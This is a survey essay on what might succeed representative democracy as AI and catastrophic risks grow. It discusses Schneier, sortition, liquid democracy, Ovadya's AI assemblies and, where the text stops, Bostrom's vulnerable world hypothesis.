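# What Might Follow Today's Democracy as AI and Catastrophic Risks Reshape Government

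## What is being asked, and what is pressing on democracy

In a representative democracy, citizens elect, at regular intervals, the people who make laws on their behalf. Its modern form dates from the American and French revolutions. Since the 1980s, some political theorists, sociologists and technologists have asked whether its institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, and what might replace them. These questions have become more pressing as artificial intelligence (AI) has improved and more people have gained access to technologies that could do harm on a global scale.

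### What would have to end

In *El futuro de la democracia* (1986; first published in Italian in 1984), the Italian political philosopher Norberto Bobbio defines democracy minimally, as a set of rules about who may make decisions that bind everyone, and by what procedure. A very large number of the group's members must have the right to take part, and normally the majority decides. Bobbio adds that voters must have real alternatives and be able to choose among them, so they need freedom of opinion, speech, assembly and association. He treats these freedoms as preliminary rules that make the democratic process possible.

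Researchers who measure democracy use a longer list of criteria. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey of the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, counts a country as an electoral democracy if its elections are free, fair and recurring, every adult can vote, parties compete freely on a reasonably level field, and the winners actually hold power. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that check the executive, and a rule of law that protects equal civil liberties. Present-day democracy, at its best, combines elections, representation, rights and checks on power, but a system can have some of these without the others. An assembly chosen by lottery would do without elections and could keep everything else, while an autocrat might abolish the vote and leave the commercial courts alone.

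Legitimacy is the right to rule. A military junta can hold power without it, and an elected government can lose the public's approval within months and still have the right to govern until the next election. So a new system that governed well and was popular would still have to show why anyone should accept its authority.

The word "post-democratic" is confusing because people use it both for a democracy that has become hollow and for whatever comes after democracy. Colin Crouch, the British sociologist who introduced "post-democracy" in the Fabian Society's *Coping with post-democracy* (2000), meant the first. He explained in *Five minutes with Colin Crouch* (Carrigan, 2013) that he modelled the word on "post-industrial". A post-industrial society still makes and uses industrial goods, but its energy and inventiveness have gone elsewhere. Similarly, a post-democracy still holds elections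 and its governments still fall, but its institutions become a "formal shell" and a small political and business elite makes the important decisions. Crouch thought Western countries were moving towards this condition but had not reached it.

Crouch (2020), in *Post-democracy after the crises*, identifies two main causes of post-democracy. Globalisation moved the big economic decisions above the nation-state, where voters could not reach them, and people stopped drawing their political identities from the old divisions of class and religion. Crouch also writes that he had paid too little attention in his earlier work to the institutions that protect democracy when citizens are not mobilised. He had underestimated xenophobic populism too, which he had taken for a challenge to post-democracy and now sees as a worse case of it.

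A successor order is a set of institutions that would replace those of present-day democracy, or change them so much that electing a parliament is no longer central to politics. It could be more democratic than what it replaced or not democratic at all. Post-democracy, by contrast, needs no new institutions, and a country could slide into it too gradually for anyone to say which year it began.

### Three pressures

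Institutions that have lasted two centuries might stop being adequate partly because information now travels differently. In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023) describes any form of government as an information system that turns what people believe and want into decisions, then collects feedback on how the decisions worked. Electing one person to travel to the capital and pass laws for everyone else made sense when travel and communication were hard. James Madison argued in 1787 that representation also offered protection against extreme views, because representatives would filter popular opinion and people with such views would live too far apart to organise. Schneier argues that social media breaks both of these safeguards.

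*AI and Democracy* (George and Klaus, 2026) cites reports that a Russian operation using AI and other digital tools influenced the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election. A court then annulled the result, and the country had to vote again. The paper also cites researchers who consider the alarm about AI in elections overblown, because 2024 had many elections and the widespread damage people had feared did not occur. Both can be true, since the votes cast in Romania's first round did not count, however many of them the operation moved.

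Scarcity is a different kind of pressure, and the argument for it starts with how growth makes political bargaining easier. Suppose a state takes 40 per cent of national income in tax and the economy grows by 3 per cent. The government then has an extra 1.2 per cent of national income to spend without raising tax rates or cutting programmes, and every party can promise its voters something at nobody's visible expense. Without growth there is no extra money, so every new promise has to be funded by higher taxes or cuts elsewhere. Schneier adds that a society can afford to waste some resources in order to increase the total only while resources are cheap. Once they are scarce, the increase can cost more than it is worth.

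The European debt crisis gives some idea of the politics that follow. Crouch says that the European Commission, the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund and an informal group of big banks picked new prime ministers for Greece and Italy, and the two parliaments could either vote them in or go without help. He admits that this account is over-simple, because the outgoing governments had doubtful democratic credentials of their own. The episode supports the claim that heavy losses can take decisions away from voters. But because the shortage was of credit, not oil or water, it doesn't support the claim that resources in general are now scarce enough to end growth, which Schneier asserts without figures. This is the least well documented of the three pressures, and it would ease if AI made economies grow faster.

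The third is catastrophic risk, the risk of harm on a global scale. It includes existential risk, where the harm would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Free societies mostly let people act and deal with any damage afterwards, and Schneier thinks this worked because one person could do only so much damage. States already require permission in advance for activities that can easily kill. Drivers need a licence, pilots need one that is much harder to get, and an agency oversees flying from day to day. Drug companies face rules at every stage from research to pharmacy sales.

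Schneier doubts that even this is enough for synthetic biology, the design and construction of organisms or their parts. A reckless pilot endangers the people on the plane and those below, but someone who built and released a contagious pathogen could harm people everywhere, and no court could undo it. The risk also grows with the number of people able to do this. To use invented figures, if ten thousand people had the necessary skill and equipment, and each had a one in a hundred thousand chance of misusing them in a given year, the yearly chance that at least one of them did so would be almost one in ten. Nobody has yet caused a global catastrophe in this way, but near-universal obedience, which is enough for traffic law, might not be enough to prevent one.

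AI also belongs on Schneier's list of dangerous technologies. Some people also see it as a possible ruler. That idea usually assumes superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work, including governing.

### From Bobbio to Schneier

Writing in 1984, Bobbio declined to predict democracy's future. He preferred the word "transformation" to "crisis" because no dictatorship had overthrown any of the democracies founded in Europe after the Second World War. He described the gap between democracy as its founders conceived it and democracy as Italians lived it as six broken promises. Organised groups had become the real political actors, though individuals were supposed to be sovereign, and deputies represented particular interests rather than the nation. Oligarchies had survived, democracy had not extended to firms or the bureaucracy, and citizens had not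 received the political education that voting was meant to give them. Worst, in his view, was the persistence of hidden power, by which he meant the mafia, irregular masonic lodges and secret services that nobody controlled.

Bobbio had no faith in computers as a remedy. He thought the idea of a "computocracy", in which every citizen sends votes to an electronic brain, was childish. Italy passed so many laws each year that a good citizen would have to vote at least once a day, and he expected so much politics to make people lose interest in it. This objection about attention still applies to every scheme that asks citizens to decide more things themselves. Schneier's speculation about an AI that votes on a person's behalf thousands of times a day is in effect a reply to it.

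In *Cyberocracy Is Coming* (1992), an essay for the American research organisation RAND, David Ronfeldt expected computers to slowly change who rules, how and why, as control of information became a dominant source of power. He called this "cyberocracy", or rule by way of information, by analogy with aristocracy (rule by the high-born) and theocracy (rule by priests). Better communications in the White House situation room, for example, shifted power without a vote or a change in the law. They let presidents and their staff run foreign policy directly, and some presidential aides used them to keep out the State and Defense departments, at times even the departments' own secretaries.

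Ronfeldt would not say which form of government would result, but thought new democratic, totalitarian and hybrid forms were all possible. In *The Prospects for Cyberocracy (Revisited)*, Ronfeldt and Varda (2008) speculated about a "nexus-state" that would succeed the nation-state and combine government through tribes, hierarchies, markets and networks.

By the time David Runciman, a professor of politics at Cambridge, published *How Democracy Ends* in 2018, many books were warning of a return to the 1930s. Runciman disagreed with most of them. He told Francis Wilkinson of Bloomberg Opinion that democracy was having a midlife crisis and would probably decline as slowly as it had grown. Getting from 1848 to universal suffrage had taken most of a century. He thought the environment, the financial system and the technological infrastructure were more likely than democracy to fail suddenly, though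 any of them could bring democracy down too.

Citizens want democracy to give them dignity, through a voice, and to solve their problems. Runciman told Joshua Cohen of the *Boston Review* that he worries these two functions are becoming separate, with experts and detached institutions solving problems while voters express themselves. His book ends with a scene very close to Crouch's post-democracy, an American presidential inauguration in 2053 at which the ceremony is intact but the problems of work, technology and climate remain untouched.

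Runciman also considers three real successors. Pragmatic authoritarianism, roughly the Chinese model, offers speed and results. Epistocracy gives political power to people with knowledge. "Liberated technology" is the vaguest. Wilkinson jokes about robot overlords, while *[Review and notes] How Democracy Ends*, a reader's summary of the book, connects it with a movement that wants to accelerate technological change. According to the summary, Runciman still prefers democracy for now because its restlessness protects against lock-in, a state of affairs that later generations cannot undo. He allows that liberated technology might one day offer something better, but with a downside more terrible than anything people have known.

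Runciman's most contestable claim is that threats to human survival paralyse democracies, whereas world wars and depressions galvanised them. He argues that this is because the questions are so technical and the dangers so diffuse. Cohen objected that mass movements against nuclear weapons had changed policy in the 1980s. Runciman conceded that the Cold War was "the big counter-example", but answered that campaigners then had two superpowers, and their leaders, to aim at. The reply is reasonable, but it reduces his thesis to the much weaker claim that the obstacle is the lack of a clear target, not that democracies cannot respond to existential danger at all.

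Schneier took up the question in April 2023 at a conference of security professionals in San Francisco. He concluded, more hopefully, that what comes after democracy might be more democracy in a very different form.

### Democracy and AI in 2026

Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, a sharp contrast with twenty years earlier. They call a country "autocratising" when its level of democracy is in marked decline and "democratising" when it is rising.

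| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries autocratising | 12 | 44 |
| Countries democratising | 27 | 18 |
| Share of world population in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
| Share of world population in liberal democracies | 17% | 7% |

The size of the global decline depends on how countries are weighted. If every country counts equally, the level of democracy is back to where it was in 1995, 10 per cent below its 2012 peak. If countries are weighted by population, it is back to its 1978 level, 30 per cent below its 2003 peak. The weighted decline is larger because the decline has been worst in some very large countries.

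Much of what the index records is rulers removing the checks on themselves. Of the 44 autocratising governments, 32 censor the media, which is the most common tactic, and 30 repress civil society. Both methods predate computers. These figures do not prove that technology or scarcity is making democracy obsolete.

The most striking case is the United States, which Nord and colleagues no longer class as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. Their measure of the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025 alone, though they judge the country's elections largely unaffected so far. Bobbio held that when the liberal state and the democratic state fall, they fall together. If he was right, American elections will not stay sound for long unless the checks on the president recover.

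AI has advanced quickly. By December 2026 the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They are not yet superintelligent, since models of the same generation still fall short of professionals at much ordinary paid work. In a 2024 Ernst & Young survey cited by George and Klaus, 64 per cent of American federal employees reported using an AI application daily or several times a week.

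### Six answers

Schneier wants more democracy, in a very different form. He thinks AI could help citizens deliberate, and he raises two other possibilities without advocating either: assemblies drawn by lottery and votes that people can pass to a proxy. Others favour a stronger state with the power to detect and stop anyone who might cause a catastrophe. Some would shift power to people with more knowledge, or let voters choose the goals and betting markets choose the policies. Others would give AI final authority once it could govern better than humans do. Defenders of representative government would keep elections and parliaments and put new limits on the power of states, companies and AI systems. Some think these designs won't matter, because whoever has economic and military power when the change comes will decide what follows.

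## More democracy in new forms

Schneier begins his case for more democracy by examining government the way a security engineer examines software. He asks who uses it, what they want from it, and how they could make it do things its designers never intended.

### Why the old machinery fails

Schneier holds that government is an information system. On this view, forms of government differ in whose wishes they take into account. A monarchy considers only the monarch's, while a modern democracy tries to collect everyone's, mainly through elections but also through opinion polls, lobbying, protests and public comments on draft rules.

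Elections convey very little of what voters think. If a campaign involves twenty yes-or-no issues, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible combinations of views on them. A voter with one of those combinations can only pick one of two candidates, so the winner has to guess the rest of the voter's views.

Schneier thinks the deeper problem is incentives. Democracies and markets both reach decisions through conflict. Parties fight for votes and firms for customers, on the theory that people pursuing their own interests will produce a result that is roughly good for all. This made sense when coordinating people directly was slow and expensive, but Schneier suspects that the balance between the costs of conflict and coordination has changed. He cites costs of conflict such as the $14.5 billion spent on the 2020 American federal elections and the $780 billion spent each year on advertising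 worldwide. He also points out that Walmart and Amazon are in effect large planned economies and do very well.

These examples support his argument less than he wants. The elections cost about 0.2 per cent of what the federal government spent that year, a modest price for deciding who controls the rest. Amazon plans its warehouses using prices from a market outside the company, and it loses customers if it plans badly. A government that replaced competition with coordination would lack both those prices and that pressure to plan well. His better point is that winning an election lets one party impose its priorities on everybody, so a party can care more about winning the next one than about governing well.

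A prize that large also attracts people who use gaps in the rules to defeat their purpose, which Schneier calls hacking. The investor Peter Thiel used a Roth IRA, an American retirement account, to avoid tax on $5 billion of income. Parties draw electoral districts they can't lose, and legislators attach unpopular clauses to bills that have to pass. Software companies patch gaps in their code when someone finds them, but in politics the people who profit from a gap can often pay to keep it open. Gaps therefore accumulate, mostly to the benefit of the rich.

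AI should make loopholes in laws easier to find. It could search a tax code for ones that no accountant has noticed, or draft clauses that quietly benefit a single company. A parliament could run the same search on a bill before passing it, but that helps only if the majority wants the loopholes closed.

So far the damage is bearable. A country can spend ten years arguing about a tax loophole before closing it and lose only money, but it can't wait that long to deal with an engineered pathogen. Schneier thinks the precautionary principle, which now requires pilots and drug companies to get permission before they act, would also stop working once a large share of ordinary jobs were as dangerous as a pilot's.

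He doesn't say what would work instead. Better incentives would leave fewer people with a reason to cheat, but they wouldn't stop the rare person who wants to cause a catastrophe. That is the largest gap in his argument and the main reason others favour a stronger state.

### Larger, smaller and faster

Schneier thinks resources are now too scarce for wasteful growth, so he would judge policies by whether a society can sustain them.

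If a group of friends includes a vegetarian and someone who keeps kosher, they choose a restaurant by talking until they find one where everyone can eat, rather than by majority vote. Families go further and share things according to need. These methods depend on people knowing one another, so societies of millions of strangers rely on ballots, laws and surveillance instead. Uber's drivers and passengers have no reason to trust each other, but they hardly need to because the company tracks and rates them all. Systems like this can keep growing, but people lose the human connection and the systems are easier to hack. Schneier hopes that technology will let more cooperative methods work in much larger groups.

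Climate change, AI and biotechnology now affect the whole planet, while many other problems are local to a town. Schneier thinks very few problems are still "the size of France or Virginia", so he wants government at both very large and very small scales. He notes that no public body has the right reach to regulate Facebook, which has more users than Christianity has followers. He also thinks national sovereignty is becoming irrelevant, but that goes too far. Nation states still have nearly all the armies, courts and tax revenue, and any planetary body would have to rely on them.

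Governments also need to act faster. If they always make rules too late, the owners of a technology end up making them instead, as Twitter did when it effectively decided what people could say in public. Schneier imagines a court telling Thiel that retirement accounts were never meant to work that way and making him pay the tax. A security engineer would call this a patch, but a lawyer might object that the court was retroactively taxing someone who had followed the rules as written. A court with that power could just as easily use it against a newspaper. Schneier admits that people could hack a faster system too, and that he hasn't settled who should have the authority to act so quickly.

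### His conclusion and his doubts

None of this obviously favours democracy, since a dictator can act quickly and needs no donors. Schneier wants more democracy because it draws on what many people know and can reliably find out when a policy has failed, both of which autocracies do badly. He blames democracy's present troubles on its eighteenth-century institutions, so he concludes that more democracy, in new forms, might replace today's version.

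He then raises several of the best objections himself. After imagining an AI that votes for each person, he tells his audience to slow down. People can safely forget how to drive once cars drive themselves, but if they forget how to run a democracy, they can no longer correct whatever runs it for them. He would therefore keep people in charge even if a machine produced better policies. A tool need not weaken people's ability to govern themselves. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* distinguishes tools that strengthen a human ability from tools that replace it, and adds that the same tool can do either, depending on the setting. Software that translates an argument between two neighbours helps them argue, but if it settles the argument for them, they get less practice at arguing.

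Disagreement is harder to deal with. Early in his talk, Schneier asks why politics can't be a game that everybody wins, but by the end he concludes that it can't. A fuel tax, for example, might leave most people better off in fifty years but some lorry drivers poorer next year. An AI can't calculate the best policy until somebody decides how much the drivers' losses count against the later gains, and people who agree on every fact will still disagree about that. Schneier settles for a politics in which people put less effort into competing with each other and more into solving the problems they share.

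Schneier also has no plan for moving from the present system to a new one, and anyone who exploits the present rules would try to exploit the transition. *Reimagining Democracy* (Schneier, 2024) reports that fifty invited participants discussed lotteries, proxy voting and AI decision-making in workshops at Harvard in 2022 and 2023, and came away with "no firm new models". In *Bruce Schneier Wants to Recreate Democracy*, he told the university's Ash Center that ideas were missing. People know how they would reform the electoral college but are much less sure what they would build from scratch.

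### *Rewiring Democracy*

*Rewiring Democracy* (2025), which Schneier wrote with the data scientist Nathan Sanders, is more practical. Schneier and Sanders keep the existing legislatures, courts and agencies and ask what AI will do inside them. Their central claim is that AI magnifies the power of whoever gives it orders.

In the interview *Rewiring Democracy* (Jacobsen, 2025), Sanders described two uses of AI in policymaking. Some of his colleagues in Massachusetts are using it to help groups agree on policy proposals. The ruler of Dubai has promised to use it to produce a legislative plan that covers both local and federal law. Anyone can do what Sanders's colleagues are doing, but the ruler's use depends on political authority that no chatbot could give an ordinary citizen.

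AI does help people with little power. Legislators with few staff often depend on lobbyists to draft their bills, and lobbyists usually want something in return. A city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used ChatGPT to help with a bill on water infrastructure, which became the first AI-written law that Sanders knows of.

But the same tools could remove civil servants' ability to resist orders, a check on rulers that constitutions rarely mention. Schneier and Sanders point out in *Democracy 2.0* that new leaders find it hard to impose their will on a large civil service but could change an AI model's instructions with almost no effort. A clerk who thinks an order is illegal can delay, object or tell a journalist, but software that replaces the clerk will do none of this unless somebody designs it to. The leaders who would order that design may not want it, because it would restrain them.

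The authors want citizens to reform the AI industry, resist harmful uses, use AI responsibly in government and renovate democratic institutions. Their most specific proposal is public AI, a model that a government agency builds under public oversight. It would compete with commercial models and set a minimum standard for them, as a public health insurer might for private insurers. Switzerland and Singapore have already released such models.

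*Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality*, a review of the book, criticizes it for listing products without asking how well they perform and for calling for transparency without explaining what that would involve. The remedies are indeed the weak part of the book. Schneier and Sanders expect AI to concentrate influence among the powerful unless democracies prevent it, but democracies would have to act through legislatures that, by Schneier's own account, the powerful have already learned to exploit.

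In *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a review for *Nature*, Virginia Eubanks (2025) rejects the basic premise that democracy is an information system. She argues that people form their preferences while governing themselves, and that officials reshape a policy as they carry it out. Democracies also exist to prevent tyranny and protect minorities, and a more accurate way of counting preferences could easily neglect those purposes. She thinks the authors she reviews assume that disagreement will disappear once everyone has good data.

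That last charge is unfair to Schneier, who said in 2023 that disagreement "goes all the way down" and that people create their preferences through learning and negotiation. But Eubanks is right that the engineering picture encourages the mistake Schneier warned against, which is to treat preferences as inputs. An AI that supplies those inputs faster then looks like an improvement. In *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, an excerpt from the book, Schneier and Sanders (2025) consider AI delegates that would sometimes vote without consulting the voter.

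Since the book came out, the two have been writing up real cases. Schneier (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Series on The Renovator*, lists a Japanese party devoted to digital democracy, the Swiss public model, a group of civic technologists in Brazil and a civic AI project in Scotland. These projects add tools to representative government without changing its structure, whereas lotteries and transferable votes would change much more.

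### Choosing decision-makers by lottery

Sortition replaces an election with a random draw from the whole population. The people chosen study a question, hear from experts and debate it, then recommend or set a policy. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, and juries are still chosen in a similar way.

A random panel resembles the population only if it is large enough. Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of the population. Each seat has a 0.9 chance of going to someone outside the group, so a panel of 12 has a 28 per cent chance (0.9^12) of including nobody from it. For a panel of 100, the chance is 0.003 per cent (0.9^100). A panel of that size will have ten members from the group on average, and only about one panel in forty will have fewer than five. But a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population would still have a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of having nobody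 on a panel of 100.

These figures assume that everyone invited accepts, and most people don't. Suppose organisers send 10,000 invitations and 300 people accept, and that graduates are 30 per cent of the population but accept three times as often as everyone else. About 169 of the 300 volunteers would be graduates, so a panel drawn at random from the volunteers would be about 56 per cent graduates, almost twice their share of the population.

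In *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, Ovadya (2023) recommends pay, childcare and care for elderly relatives, which help people who would otherwise have to refuse. Quotas correct much of the remaining bias. In this example, the organisers require a panel of 100 to have 30 graduates and 70 others, so each graduate who volunteered would have an 18 per cent chance of a seat and each other volunteer a 53 per cent chance. The odds are deliberately unequal, to offset graduates' greater willingness to volunteer.

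Citizens' assemblies set quotas for age, sex, region and education, so they need an algorithm to find a panel that satisfies every quota. A crude algorithm that fills the seats one by one can leave some volunteers with almost no chance of selection. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Bailey Flanigan and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that finds many panels that meet all the quotas and gives each panel a probability. It adjusts those probabilities to make the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then draws one panel.

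An algorithm can balance a panel only on traits that the organisers measure. If people who distrust the government throw the invitation away, regardless of their age or education, the panel will be more trusting of the government than the public is, and quotas for age and education won't correct this.

### Lottery-chosen legislatures

Most citizens' assemblies advise an elected government. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, would let them make law.

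The *Federalist Papers*, which defended the American constitution in the 1780s, treated the decisions of elected elites as the people's own because the people had voted for them. Landemore thinks history has refuted this. According to The Nation, she regards the system as openly oligarchic and its elites as too often unresponsive, and she thinks people are now rebelling against it. *The Problem With Representative Democracy* (Landemore, 2026) begins with the French carbon tax of 2018. An elected government with a comfortable majority was responsible for the tax, and by November drivers in yellow vests were blocking roundabouts across the country.

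Her alternative, "open democracy", has five principles: participation rights, deliberation, majority rule, democratic representation and transparency. Its central institution in *Open Democracy* (2020) is an assembly of 150 to 1,000 people chosen by lottery. The assembly can set its own agenda, sits for a few days to a few years, and stays in touch with everyone else through online platforms. A lottery gives everyone the same chance of office, whereas elections give citizens an equal vote but in practice give only the ambitious and well connected a real chance of office.

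Even when every adult has the same chance of being chosen for an assembly, that chance can be very small. In a country of 50 million adults with an assembly of 500 that changes every year, 30,000 people would serve over sixty years, or about one adult in 1,700. For every adult to serve once in that time, the country would need more than 8,000 assemblies of 100 people each year, and it would never find enough skilled people to run them. Landemore has therefore speculated that AI could facilitate a rolling series of assemblies that included a large share of the population. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, which discusses the idea, objects that it covers only one aspect of democracy, deliberation. A random panel can't bring together people who share an interest and help them act on it, as parties and unions do.

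A single assembly would also be a tempting target for lobbyists. Jacobin's *Sortition Can Help Cure What Ails Our Democracy* (2025), by the former Vermont legislator Terry Bouricius, proposes dividing lawmaking among several bodies chosen by lottery. Bouricius spent twenty years in elected office and doesn't think electing different politicians would help. People who have spent months drafting a bill grow attached to it, so a fresh panel can better judge whether it should pass. Lobbyists also have less time to reach a panel that meets briefly.

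### Members whom nobody can vote out

Many people reject sortition, the choice of assembly members by lottery, because voters can't remove the members. Voters can dismiss a bad elected legislator, so one who wants to keep the seat has a reason to listen to them. A member chosen by lottery leaves on a fixed date however well or badly the assembly has governed.

But the need to win re-election also makes legislators depend on donors, and can make winning matter more to them than governing. Ovadya argues that sortition removes many of these perverse incentives. Members chosen by lot have no next campaign, so they don't need campaign donations. Someone could still offer them a bribe or a job, so they would need strict rules on both.

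Regular lotteries can also change a legislature's majority more reliably than elections do. Suppose 55 per cent of the public want to repeal a law. A new random panel of 100 will have a majority for repeal about 82 per cent of the time, and a panel of 500 about 99 per cent of the time. An elected chamber full of safe seats can ignore a public majority of that size for years. The panel's members may still change their minds as they do their job of studying the law.

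Other bodies can provide some of the scrutiny that voters provide now. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a small lottery-chosen body decides which questions matter most and a larger one deliberates on them. Ovadya notes that assemblies linked in this way can check each other. Dissent's *Give Political Power to Ordinary People* proposes lottery-chosen "oversight juries", in which ordinary citizens would work with experts without simply deferring to them. Such a jury could also examine an assembly's conduct. Athens audited its officials when they left office and could punish those who had abused their position.

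All this is a good answer for a panel that considers one question and then disbands, but a weaker one for a permanent legislature. If such a legislature governed badly, citizens couldn't organise to remove it and could only hope that the next draw produced a better one. An election lets them reject a government peacefully on a known date. The objection therefore succeeds unless a lottery-chosen legislature has some equivalent check, most obviously a rule that a certain number of signatures forces a referendum on any law or on dissolving the assembly.

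### Assemblies on AI

Aviv Ovadya, who works on democratic ways to govern technology, wants to use assemblies for decisions about AI itself. He fears that powerful companies or authoritarian states might control the most capable systems alone, or that everyone might have unrestricted access to them, in which case a few people could do irreversible harm. He thinks democracies could avoid both outcomes if they could make decisions quickly and across borders, in a way that people accepted.

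Ovadya envisions assemblies of 40 to 800 members, who often spend forty hours or more on a question. Because there are so few members, organisers can spend far more on each of them. A hypothetical budget of $5 million would provide $5 for each of a million voters, enough for a leaflet, or $10,000 for each of 500 assembly members, which could pay for their time, travel and the experts they question. Ovadya suggests that this preparation might also make members harder to manipulate with AI-generated advertising than busy voters who rely on instinct.

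AI companies mostly decide on their own which principles their systems will follow. Ovadya proposes that a company, or a group of companies, convene an assembly every three months to update those principles. An independent organisation would run the assembly to limit the company's influence over it. The United Nations could hold similar assemblies on matters that need global agreement, such as whether developers must train AI not to help anyone make biological weapons.

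By 2023, a few technology companies had taken steps to make decisions more democratically. Meta had held a deliberation across 32 countries, in 19 languages, on policies that involved trade-offs between privacy and security. Twitter had planned a pilot with Ovadya's help, but the company's sale in 2022 stalled it. OpenAI had started a programme to fund ten experiments in democratic decision-making about AI, with Ovadya as an adviser.

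Meta showed that a company can organise a discussion on this scale, but a company may not obey the result. If it chooses the question, pays for the meeting and can ignore the answer, it has given up no power. Ovadya admits that Meta's process was far from perfectly democratic. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) later proposed a set of "democracy levels" for judging how democratic such efforts are.

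If organisers of a world assembly drew members in proportion to population, about three quarters would come from autocracies, by the count of Nord and colleagues, and many of them couldn't safely say what they thought. Ovadya has some hope that authoritarian governments would take part. Chinese citizens joined a global pilot assembly on climate, and he thinks the Chinese government might accept more such assemblies if it could control how news of them reached people at home. That control would undermine one way an assembly earns the wider public's acceptance, which, on Ovadya's own account, is by letting people watch others like themselves learn about an issue and change their minds.

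### Passing a vote to someone else

Liquid democracy lets everyone take part in a decision, whereas a lottery leaves nearly everyone out. People can also hand over their vote when they are busy. If Ana gives her vote to Ben, and Ben passes both hers and his own to Chloe, Chloe casts three votes. Ana can take her vote back at any time, and she can choose different proxies for different subjects, such as a nurse for health and a farmer for agriculture. In *December's Reimagining Democracy Workshop* (2023), a post carried by the security site Vumetric, Schneier imagined people assigning their votes issue by issue, or putting forward their own views and collecting support. Shareholders already do something similar when they let a proxy vote at a company's annual meeting.

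A large country would need computers to run delegated voting. Theorists made rapid progress on it in the late 1960s, when they began to see what computers could do. The system has to trace each chain of delegation and update it whenever someone changes their mind. It also has to detect loops, because if Ana delegates to Ben and Ben delegates to Ana, neither vote is cast.

A few popular proxies can accumulate many votes. If 600 members of an association take part in a decision and three well-known members vote on behalf of 150 others in total, those three cast 153 of the 600 votes. When they agree, they lose only if more than two thirds of the other 447 votes go against them.

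Germany's Pirate Party ran the best-known trial, on an online platform called LiquidFeedback. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), Christoph Kling and colleagues found that some "super-voters" collected enough proxies to have great power over the results. But these members didn't make full use of that power, and they often voted with the majority.

This is reassuring about the Pirates, but it is much weaker evidence about a national government, because the Pirates all belonged to one party and their online votes did not make law. A proxy with a million votes on a tax bill would be worth bribing or threatening. The secret ballot protects ordinary voters from both, because nobody can check how they voted. Proxies can't have that protection, since the people who gave them their votes need to see how they use them to decide whether to take them back.

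Concentrating votes in a few proxies can also make a group's judgement worse, even when every proxy is better informed than the people who chose them. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, and err independently, a majority of them will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they instead give their votes, in roughly equal shares, to three experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time, the majority of the experts will be right only about 90 per cent of the time. Each person has picked a better judge, but the group now depends on three judgements instead of 101. Real voters often share misinformation, so their mistakes aren't independent and the true loss would be smaller.

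AI might help people find suitable proxies. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a chapter by Talmon and colleagues on delegation by similarity, in which people pass their votes to others who think as they do. Software would reduce the concentration of votes in a few proxies if it spread them over thousands of little-known but suitable people, but would increase it if it kept recommending the same famous names.

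Liquid democracy at least addresses the complaint about removal, because a voter can dismiss a proxy at any time without waiting for an election or a lottery draw.

### Upgrading one function at a time

Geoff Mulgan, a professor at University College London who once headed the British government's strategy unit, and Alex Fischer, of the Australian Resilient Democracy Network, wrote *Work in Progress* (2026) for the think tank Demos. They argue that democracy hasn't failed as an idea but that many of its practices still date from the nineteenth century. They treat it as a set of connected functions, including elections, decision-making, public services, scrutiny, knowledge and citizen participation, and ask how to strengthen each rather than looking for a single new mechanism. The paper draws on more than 50 innovations from over 25 countries. It also calls for investment in "cognitive infrastructure",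 which would help a democracy use what its citizens collectively know.

This approach is attractive because no one mechanism does every job well. A panel chosen by lottery can judge a hard question carefully but is a poor way to dismiss a government. Elections let voters do that, but the results give little guidance on any single issue. A country that works function by function can use each mechanism where it is strong, and can drop a failed experiment without putting everything else at risk. Since the functions are connected, however, improving one may achieve little if another is weak. For example, an assembly might write an excellent housing policy that the ministry lacks the staff to carry out.

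In another chapter that Pournaras and colleagues summarise, Helbing and colleagues divide the work into repair, revival and upgrading. Repair restores safeguards such as the rule of law and the separation of powers, revival strengthens neglected practices such as public debate, and upgrading adds digital methods of voting and deliberation. In many countries repair has to come first, because a government that censors the press can also censor what a citizens' assembly reads or choose which experts it hears.

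A gradual approach also supplies the first step that Schneier's talk lacked, though that step is still hard to take. Mulgan (2026), in *Democracy is stuck in the 19th century*, describes a Catch-22 in which every reform needs the consent of people who did well under the old rules. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has promised some form of proportional representation after the next election, and must now win over Labour MPs who owe their seats to the present system. Most of those MPs would still have some prospect of a seat under proportional representation, whereas a House of Commons chosen by lottery would give them only the same chance as everyone else.

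## A stronger state to prevent catastrophe

Assemblies and transferable votes wouldn't stop the rare person who wants to cause a catastrophe. Some writers conclude that humanity can survive certain technologies only under a state that monitors people and stops them far more effectively than any democracy does now. Others had already reached a similar conclusion because of scarcity, and climate change has revived their argument.

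### The urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

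Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball, Bostrom's term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the bomb. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a bomb could be made from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. To persuade colleagues to keep quiet, Szilard would have had to tell them the secret. A government could close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would try to guess why, and foreign scientists would make the same discovery. It could ban glass, but pieces would remain for decades. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people abandon the cities and the police execute anyone they catch with banned materials.

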